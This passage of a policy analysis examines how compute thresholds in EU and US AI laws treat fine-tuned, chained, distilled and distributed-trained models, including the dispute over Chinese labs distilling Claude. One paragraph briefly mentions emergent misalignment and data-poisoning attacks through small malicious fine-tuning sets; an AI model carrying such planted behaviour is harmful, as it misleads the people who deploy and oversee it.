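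Under the annex to the guidelines, by contrast, when a developer builds on existing parameters, the compute that went into those parameters counts toward the new model's cumulative total. The two passages can be reconciled if the one-third test is applied first.

| Later training | Total | Who does it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 | The original provider | Must notify the Commission; systemic risk presumed |
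| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 | Another company | Below one third, so not a provider and no duties |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 | Another company | Above one third, so a provider; under the annex the total counts and systemic risk is presumed |

The first two rows describe the same model with the same total compute, but only one of them leads to duties. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification made a significant change. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a company planning its budget will probably rely on the number. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the Act itself, arguing that it does not clearly define an AI model or say how much change creates a new one, which leaves doubt about whether anyone is responsible for certain modified models.

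Restoring the draft provision would close the gap, but it would also put heavy duties on some small companies that did little of the training. If the base model took 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, a small company that added 2 × 10^22 would take the total past 10^25 and have the same duties as a frontier laboratory, despite doing only 0.2% of the computation.

### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos look for the smallest amount of fine-tuning that reliably makes a model better in general, and propose to count fine-tuning only above that amount. Their measure is test loss, the size of a model's prediction errors on text that it did not see in training. They rely on the scaling law in a 2022 DeepMind paper about a model named Chinchilla, in which loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The loss measurements vary by about 1% by chance, so they require a fall of 2%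 to be 95% sure that an improvement is real. The extra compute needed, x, then follows from:

(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98, so x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 = 0.144

The fall in loss that Pistillo and Villalobos consider detectable corresponds to 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. Fine-tuning that used more than 15% of the original compute would count toward the American threshold of 10^26 operations, whether the developer did it at once or in installments. Ordinary fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, so nearly all users would be exempt. By the same formula, the EU's threshold of one third of the original compute corresponds to a 4.2% fall in loss, about twice what Pistillo and Villalobos consider detectable.

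Pistillo and Villalobos say that, with a 15% rule, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But 15% more compute takes such a model only to 1.7 × 10^25. To reach 10^26 with 15% more, a model has to start at about 8.7 × 10^25. One that starts at 1.5 × 10^25 needs 8.5 × 10^25 more, almost six times its original compute. The 1.5 × 10^25 figure may come from taking 15% of 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos also use it to argue that the rule would be easy to enforce, since fewer than ten developers had trained models above that level. The correction does not weaken that argument, because even fewer had come near 8.7 × 10^25.

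A more serious weakness is that the 15% depends on how precisely researchers can measure loss. If they could measure it twice as precisely, a fall of 1% would be enough, and the line would move to about 7% even though the danger of the models hadn't changed. The calculation also treats fine-tuning as more of the same general training. This is accurate for a company that continues training on a broad mix of text, which is the loophole that concerns Pistillo and Villalobos, but not for one that trains a model for a particular purpose.

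### Cheap changes with large effects

Fine-tuning a model for a particular purpose can change what it does with very little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models from 2021 and 2022 that improved markedly on tests after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute. Two of the families were trained to follow instructions, and the third, Minerva, was trained on mathematical texts. They also mention a method called UL2R that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. They argue that fine-tuning mostly brings out or sharpens abilities the model already has. This may be true, but an ability that was only hard to reach before is as useful to someone planning a cyberattack as a new one.

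Harmful changes can take even less compute. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways, and to attacks that plant a few malicious examples in the training data. Their main example is a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from an online forum. The resulting model is far riskier than the original, but the compute used is far below the one-third threshold.

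One proposal would keep the one-third compute test and add a short risk review called consequence scanning. The modifier lists what could go wrong because of the change and how bad it would be. A modifier that finds a major risk becomes a provider, even if it used little compute. Fine-tuning on a manufacturer's well-kept records would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The weakness is that modifiers review their own changes, so a careless company may miss a risk and a malicious one will not report it. But for honest companies, the review is much cheaper than a full set of tests. It also makes them examine the training data, which is often more informative about a small modification than the compute used.

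### Judging a modified model by its behavior

A regulator could instead test whether the modified model behaves differently. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned a study of this option. The study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), compares two measures.

The first compares the models' general abilities. Testers score both models in four broad areas and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Suppose the original scores 5, 6, 4 and 5. One company raises the first score to 6, and a second company then modifies the result, raising the third score from 4 to 5. The first company's model is at a distance of 1 from the original, and the second company's is at a distance of 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single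 difference, which would still be 1 after both changes, because the sum grows with each successive change in the same direction. It therefore suits chains of modifications, provided that testers always compare with the original. Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor would give a distance of 1 both times.

The second measure compares the two models' answers question by question on multiple-choice tests and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they would give the same answer about 65% of the time even if unrelated. If they agree on 90%, the corrected similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

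These measures can give opposite results. A model could keep the same overall scores while getting different questions right, or answer almost every question as before but improve greatly on the hardest ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor the first measure for general-purpose models because testers already need those scores to decide whether a model is general-purpose. They accept that this measure would not treat a model as new if it had improved at only a few specific tasks. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or weapons may care most about those tasks, and the question-by-question measure on a specialized test would be better for that purpose.

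Neither measure distinguishes improvement from decline. A compressed copy that is slightly worse at everything is still some distance from the original, though its maker would have little reason to expect new duties. A regulator could fix this by counting only gains, or by testing for specific dangerous abilities. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of models that carry out long tasks on a computer.

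The study leaves the choice of thresholds to policymakers. It suggests that regulators run the tests on a range of modified models to see which simple facts, such as compute or the amount of data, best predict a large change in behavior. The European Commission (2025) reports that this series of studies informed its guidelines, but the guidelines still use compute as the only indicator. That is understandable, because any company can calculate its compute, while running behavioral tests on each of the roughly 2,500 models that appear on Hugging Face every day would be infeasible. The tests seem more useful for checking whether one third is a sensible threshold, and for examining models that a regulator already has a reason to investigate.

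### Ten modifiers in a row

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model trained with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten companies then train it further, one after another, each starting from the previous company's version and adding 30% more compute. If each adds 30% of the original model's compute, the total after ten steps is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4 times the original. If each adds 30% of its predecessor's total, the result is 1.3^10, or about 13.8 times the original.

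| Total compute after | Each adds 30% of the first model's compute | Each adds 30% of its predecessor's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 modifiers | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 1 modifier | 9.8 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| 2 modifiers | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 modifiers | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 10 modifiers | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Both chains pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold at the second company, and the second chain ends slightly above the American threshold. But no company used more than a third of the compute used to train the model it started from. If a single company had done all the training in either chain, it would have had to notify the Commission after the second step.

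The guidelines compare a modification with "the original model" but don't explain what that means when the base model is itself a modified model. If it means the first model in the chain rather than the immediate predecessor, the second company in the right-hand column becomes a provider, because it uses 39% of the first model's compute. No company in the left-hand column becomes a provider on either reading, since each adds exactly 30% of the first model's compute and a shrinking share of its predecessor's. Under the narrow reading of SB 53, neither chain is covered, because even the last company in the right-hand column uses only 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP itself.

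Nobody appears to have documented a chain like this. At the rental price used earlier, each step in the left-hand column would cost about $3 million, and the last step in the right-hand column about $33 million. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute. At that rate, even a family tree 40 generations deep, about the deepest that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face, would add only about 50% to the original compute. Ten rounds of training are also not equivalent to one large run with the same total compute, because a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones. The example shows a loophole that developers could use once they have a reason to, but for now real chains are more likely to accumulate abilities than compute.

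Air law has the same gap for the plant that adds 35 tons at a time, and its tests would not close the gap for AI. Each company's work depends completely on its predecessor's, so the projects are closely connected technically, but the companies have no common plan or budget. A three-year presumption would not help either, because several generations of models may appear in that time.

### Keeping a running total

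To keep the running total proposed earlier for such chains, each company would publish the total compute its predecessor reported and the compute it added, and the next company would start from the sum. These records do not exist. Under the EU rules, a company that modifies a model using less than one third of the original compute has no duty to document anything. Developers of open-source models are also exempt from most documentation duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk category. The fifth company in a chain may therefore be unable to find out what the first four did. Hacker and Holweg propose a public database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which would fill this gap if entering a modification took only a few minutes. A minimum for entries, such as 1% of the original compute, would exempt most hobbyists.

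Placing all the duties on the company that crosses the threshold is simple but can be unfair, as with the small company that added 0.2%. It also gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, or to start from a different model. The EU Act's preamble limits a modifier's documentation duties to its own changes, and testing duties could be limited in the same way. The company that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator and test what it changed, and the regulator would decide whether the complete model needs a full evaluation and who can best carry it out.

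Another approach puts the duty on the developer of the base model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring such developers to prevent fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, or to watch for prohibited modifications and withdraw access. A developer can do this when customers fine-tune through its own service, where it can measure every job, but not once people have downloaded the parameters.

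A regulator could also approve later changes in advance, as EPA does when it lets a factory alter its equipment freely under a plant-wide cap. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes two rules of this kind. The EU AI Act does not treat retraining a high-risk system as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device, and changes that follow the plan and meet its test criteria need no new application. A developer of a general-purpose model could agree with the regulator on which tests each new version must pass. This suits a company that updates its own model every few months, because someone is responsible for the plan. It is less suited to a series of unrelated developers who each modify the previous one's model. Pacchiardi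 and colleagues also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behavior.

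## Counting distillation

A regulator can keep a running total of the compute used on a model as it passes from one modifier to the next, because each modifier starts from the previous one's parameters. In distillation, the student model learns only from text that the teacher model generated. It inherits no parameters that a regulator could trace, and its total doesn't include the teacher's training compute.

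### What the student gets from the teacher

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to repair software. Without a teacher model, it has its own model attempt thousands of repairs, tests each one, and trains on those that pass. If one attempt in 50 passes, the developer needs 50 attempts, on average, for each usable example. With a teacher that succeeds four times in five, it needs only 1.25. The teacher became that good through its own long training, which the developer pays for only through the price of the teacher's answers.

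In the original method, from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, coauthor of *The ATOM Report*, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough information to do this. Most developers now train on text the teacher generates instead, so Lambert prefers the broader term "synthetic data".

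*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) counts the compute used to generate that text as a separate part of the total for distillation. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. A teacher with 2 trillion parameters uses 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 200 billion tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter student described earlier on that many tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP, or 1/80 as much. But if training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, generating the text takes only 0.4% as much.

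The work of writing the teacher's text is also hard to count, because a developer can reuse the text. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured the energy used at each stage and found that distillation used more energy than ordinary fine-tuning when the teacher's outputs served only one student, but became competitive when several students shared them. If ten students learn from the same text, a regulator who attributes all of the work to each student counts it ten times. Dividing the work by ten makes each student look smaller simply because there are more of them.

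### How much compute distillation saves

Legal writers usually start from an old figure. In MiniLLM, a 2023 experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses newer evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach several sizes of Qwen2.5, models that Alibaba had already trained. The sizes below count only the parameters a model uses for each token.

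| Model | Parameters in use | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's skill at mathematics but little of its skill at science, where guessing alone would score 25%. Epoch AI compared the students with models that reached the same scores without distillation, and found that distillation reduced pre-training compute several-fold on the science test and at least a hundredfold on MATH. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of distillation. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/5,000 of the 4 × 10^24 that Epoch AI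 estimates for R1.

Savings on a broad range of skills are smaller and harder to measure. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved in that case. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in compute by several times but probably can't close it. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models for particular tests.

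*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared types of teaching text using a student model, Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. Training on worked solutions from commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI raised the score to between 52% and 55%. But on the harder MATH problems, worked solutions raised it to only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for answers alone. Because the starting score on GSM8K was so low, part of the gain there probably came from learning how to lay out a solution.

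No single conversion factor fits these results. A factor of three or five might be fair for a general-purpose student model, but it would greatly understate how much distillation helped a specialized one.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, mostly aimed at coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, shared infrastructure and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Johnson's *White House accuses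 Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of 28.8 million such exchanges over six weeks.

Few people dispute that the distillation happened. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of it. People disagree about how much the companies gained. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible, since 150,000 examples barely amount to an experiment. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's comparable dataset. Lambert thinks that amount could meaningfully improve a model. But training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes the other model worse, and the best models now also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts rather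 than another model's.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), written from a model developer's point of view, likewise argues that Chinese progress would not slow much if access to American models ended. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, argues the opposite, on the grounds that companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to run such elaborate operations if they gained nothing, and that using American models' answers saves them scarce chips. The paper also explains why nobody has settled the question. A clean test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have. Comparing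 finished models does not help much, because a company that is strong in coding may have distilled that skill or worked harder on it.

The sceptics have the stronger case on at least one model. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew, and Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argues that Fable came out too late to have had much influence on K3. On the wider question, the lack of a measured effect is not evidence that the effect is small. Anthropic's figures count exchanges, which measure effort but not results. Both sides also have a stake in the question, since Anthropic competes with these companies and Lambert builds open models with synthetic data.

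The dispute also concerns unusually large student models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a company that can train such a model has plenty of its own skill and compute. Lambert notes that distillation helps most where a developer lacks a full training process for some ability. Small developers usually do, so they may gain proportionally more than Moonshot did.

### One student under four rules

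One case shows how differently the laws treat distillation. An American start-up trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Of these tokens, 200 billion come from a teacher model with 2 trillion parameters, whose training took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data toward training compute, and so does the annex to the Commission's guidelines, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Including it brings the student's total to 5.8 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The student would cross that threshold only if the teacher generated 1.25 trillion tokens, three times Lambert's highest estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The one-third test for modified models does not apply if the student is a new model.

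*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines more strictly. Under this interpretation, the original model's compute also counts toward distilled versions, so a smaller version of a general-purpose model is still a general-purpose model. The start-up's student is one anyway, but if the same interpretation applied to systemic risk, the student's total would rise to more than 2 × 10^26. Counting the original model's compute makes sense for a company that distills its own model, but a start-up that buys answers from a competitor seldom knows how much compute the seller used.

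Under California's SB 53, the student reaches 5% of the threshold. Distillation is hard to classify as one of the later modifications that the law counts, because it does not change the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a company could exploit such a rule by training a large teacher, never releasing it, and selling only the student. The state laws would still cover that company, because its status depends on what it has trained. Large frontier developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But they must publish a report before release only for frontier models, so the company could sell the student without one.

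New York's RAISE Act originally counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law's duties fell on developers whose compute spending exceeded $5 million for any one frontier model and $100 million overall. At the rental price used earlier, the start-up's run costs about $7 million, so it would exceed the first threshold but, having trained nothing else, not the second. The distillation clause would mostly have applied to large companies selling models distilled from their own or a rival's.

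Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced New York's definition of a frontier model with California's, which has no distillation clause. The change was made for consistency between the states, and Cooley reports no objection to the clause itself. The clause also never took effect, so its repeal is poor evidence that it was unworkable.

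Pistillo and Villalobos propose dividing the thresholds by ten for distilled models, which is the same as multiplying the student's compute by ten. The start-up's student then counts as 5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and half the American one. They take the factor from earlier models, but their examples vary widely. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, while MiniMA used 50 times less compute than its teacher. Their other option is to cover every student, however small, whose teacher is above the threshold.

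| Rule | How it counts the start-up's student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, synthetic data included | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Lighter duties only |
| California SB 53 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a frontier model |
| New York's original clause (repealed) | By its teacher | Frontier model, but the start-up has spent too little to owe duties |
| Tenfold adjustment | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Above the EU threshold, below the American one |
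| Every student of a covered teacher | By its teacher | Covered in both |

Microsoft's phi-4, which learned partly from GPT-4o's text, would fall just under the European threshold even after the tenfold adjustment, which raises its 9 × 10^23 FLOP to 9 × 10^24. Covering every student of a large teacher would include phi-4, but it would also cover a graduate student who trains a tiny model on a few thousand answers. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their proposals would burden few developers, because fewer than 40 organizations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. That supports the tenfold adjustment but not the broader option, which has no lower limit. They acknowledge that the number could grow, since six people built one of their examples, Orca. A minimum for the student's own run, perhaps 5 × 10^23 FLOP (about $700,000 at the same rental price), would exempt the graduate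 student and still include phi-4.

### Chains of teachers and text of unknown origin

A model distilled from one model can be used to train another. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained the base of its model Inkling independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi K2.5 had been distilled from Claude, a rule would have to specify whether Inkling also counts as a student of Claude. If coverage passes to every later generation, almost every model will eventually be covered. If it stops after one generation, a developer can avoid it by distilling through an intermediate model.

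The tenfold adjustment has the same problem. A second student trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the first student's answers counts as 5 × 10^24 FLOP if the adjustment applies once and 5 × 10^25 if it applies twice. Applying it twice assumes that the savings multiply, which no evidence in this debate shows. Stopping after one step seems more defensible, as long as the rule forbids companies from inserting an intermediate model merely to avoid it.

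Much of the text that developers now collect from the internet is unlabeled AI output. A developer who trains on it gains a little from many teacher models without choosing any of them, and could not calculate how much compute went into it. A rule could be limited to developers who knowingly use the outputs of an identified model. It would cover a developer who downloads a public dataset whose makers name the teacher model, but not one who only collects web pages.

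Ordinary uses of AI-written data cause more trouble, because the compute a teacher model uses is a poor measure of how much it teaches. A developer might have a 2-trillion-parameter model read a trillion tokens of web text and mark the poor pages for deletion, which would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP but pass on little of the model's skill. R1 could write the 4 billion tokens used to train its students in mathematics with about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth as much. A rule that counted the teacher's compute would therefore penalize data cleaning but overlook distillation.

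The teacher's size can also be misleading. Lambert reports that the makers of the leading open recipes for reasoning models struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often worked best. A rule based only on whether the teacher was above the threshold would miss students trained by these smaller models. It would be more accurate to ask what the developer used the teacher for and then test the student on that skill.

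### Evidence that one model learned from another

Applying any of these rules except SB 53 requires knowing which model was the teacher, which an uncooperative developer will not disclose. Comparing parameters can expose a fine-tuned copy but reveals little about distillation. For the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, it would identify the original Qwen2.5 model but not R1.

The student's behavior gives some clues about distillation. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning text, where such phrases recur. But a model could also pick up the phrase from another student or a web page, so this is weak evidence of deliberate copying. Unusual shared mistakes are better evidence, though two models trained on the same public text will share some mistakes even if neither was trained on the other's output.

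A watermark allows a more precise test. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into halves, differently at each token, and the teacher slightly favors one half. Ordinary text uses the favored half 50% of the time, while a student that learned from enough of the teacher's text might use it 52% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, a model that had not learned from the teacher's text would reach 52% by chance about one time in ten. In 10,000 tokens, it would do so about once in 30,000 times, if each token is independent. Even a small trace is therefore clear evidence in a large enough sample. However, the test works only if the teacher had a watermark, and a student's developer can weaken the trace by having another model reword the training text. The test also cannot show whether the developer got the text from the teacher or from a public collection.

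According to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. A regulator needs to know how often a watermark test is wrong before acting on its results. Suppose a test catches 95% of distilled models and wrongly flags 2% of others. Among 10,000 models, 200 of them distilled, it would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag 196. An agency could use such a test to choose whom to investigate, but if it made accusations on the test alone, more than half would be false.

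Records of how the teacher model was used are stronger evidence. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with "high confidence", although it published no error rate. The records also have gaps. CNAS notes that a company can divide its requests among OpenAI's own service, Microsoft and Amazon, so that each sees only a fragment. Amazon also promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the companies that made the models. For honest developers, the easiest way to get evidence would be to require them to record which models supplied their training text. A regulator could then check those records against a seller's.

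### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

A bill in Congress treats distillation as theft. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on April 15, 2026. The bill targets "model extraction attacks", meaning the unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's abilities in order to build or improve another model. To qualify, the extraction must get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from patterns such as coordinated accounts, or heavy use that coincides with the development of a rival model.

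The State Department would have 180 days to assess which foreign companies had carried out such attacks, and would publish a list of attackers. A government committee would then vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Their affiliates could also be listed, based on a 50% ownership test. The president could also freeze offenders' property in the United States.

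The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on April 22. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists no vote by the full House. Huizenga also offered the text as an amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The act was not yet law on November 15, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate proposal to have the federal standards agency NIST help companies counter foreign distillation.

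Fedasiuk argues that the government should punish fraud and leave distillation alone, since every AI laboratory uses it and nobody could enforce a ban. H.R. 8283 mostly takes this approach and protects training that the model's owner permits. But it counts breaking the terms of service as an attack, even without deception. A French laboratory that paid for an account in its own name and trained on the answers against the seller's terms could end up on the list. American AI companies would in effect decide, through their contracts, which foreign developers may train on their models' answers.

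The bill does little to limit the danger from the student. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, for example against help with biological weapons. That risk is real, but it doesn't depend on fraud. A student trained on 200 billion tokens of a teacher's programming solutions may learn to attack software without ever seeing the teacher refuse a request, even if its developer paid for the text. The bill applies only to foreign companies, so the start-up in the example would escape it even if it had broken the seller's terms. A foreign company that distilled an open-weight model would escape it too. Yet the bill could lead to sanctions over a harmless student that translates recipes.

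One provision would help with safety indirectly by requiring the State Department's assessment to examine the strengths and weaknesses of methods for detecting extraction. This could supply some of the missing error rates. A safety law would still need its own trigger, such as the student model's tested abilities, and would have to apply to both American and foreign developers.

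## Adding up training split across machines, owners or accounts

With distributed training, unlike distillation, there is little doubt about which compute should count. But the records of that compute may be split among several data centers, companies or cloud accounts, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the total.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters. In a data center they do this after every step, over very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, a single exchange over a home connection would take about eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years. Developers avoid this by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges and by sending only the most important part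 of each update. This makes the model somewhat worse, and Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind, measured by compute. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join or leave during the run. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) gives the number of participants as about 20, while *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) gives it as more than 70. Turnover during the run could explain the difference.

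Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventional model of similar size trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. But Llama 2 came out in 2023. Clark thinks Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

Later projects have spread training over cheaper equipment without using as much compute. The table estimates compute with the Commission's shortcut.

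| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 approved sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 20 participants with eight chips or more |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
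| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 rented chips in five data centers |

Orion-100B has the most parameters, but its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training it after about two days to save money. Cruz presents the run in *Orion-100B* as a demonstration that the system works. Each Orion participant needs only one chip, which rents for about $1.25 an hour, whereas Cruz says taking part in Covenant-72B costs about $50 an hour.

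Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. It still expects internet training to stay behind the leading models for the rest of this decade, mainly because it will be hard for these networks to gather enough chips. But legal thresholds are fixed, so internet runs could cross them without catching up with the leading models. If compute kept growing 20-fold a year, a run could pass the EU's 10^25 threshold about a year after Covenant-72B and the American 10^26 threshold within two years.

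That trend may already have slowed. If it had continued, someone would by now have completed a run about nine times as large as Covenant-72B, and nobody appears to have done so. BlockEden.xyz reported in April 2026 on a plan for a model with a trillion parameters. If the model used all of them for every token, training it on as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25. A volunteer network could do more computation than that. At its peak, Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, was fast enough to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

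### Who develops a jointly trained model

Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B, but the company Covenant AI made the decisions. Its team chose the model's design and training text, lengthened the schedule when too few participants turned up, and made the updates smaller when progress stalled. Software called a validator tested the participants' updates and picked which ones to use in each round. Covenant AI then did the fine-tuning itself and released the model under an open license. The test in EPA's 2018 letter on common control was who could dictate decisions. By that test, Covenant AI is the developer and the participants are suppliers.

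Whether regulators count the whole run or each participant separately matters in Europe. The whole run used more than 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose, so Covenant AI would have the lighter duties if it put the model on the European market. An average participant supplied only about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so counting participants separately would miss the run, even though its organizers had announced it publicly.

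Pluralis-8B is a harder case. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain that each machine holds only one section of the model, so no participant ever has all the parameters. They write that no single entity "owns or orchestrates the cluster". Even so, one program, the Authorizer, admits every participant, checks their software and assigns them a section. Pluralis Research also hosts the services that monitor the run and save its progress. The company seems to have enough control to count as the developer.

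Pluralis-8B is far too small for the strictest duties to apply, but the developer of a larger model trained this way could not test it unless the participants assembled the pieces held on their machines or ran them together. A rule could require the coordinator to arrange this before release, and treat failure to do so as a failure to test. Splitting the model does help with security, since a thief who broke into one machine would get only part of it.

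Some projects have no obvious coordinator. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, runs Project Tapestry, in which institutions train shared models while keeping their data local. AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* (2026) reports a first result from four sites in three countries, with participants including BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* is a 10-billion-parameter model produced by an open competition to improve it. Whoever sets the scoring in that competition may have more influence than any contributor, and the process is more like a series of developers modifying a model in turn than a single training run.

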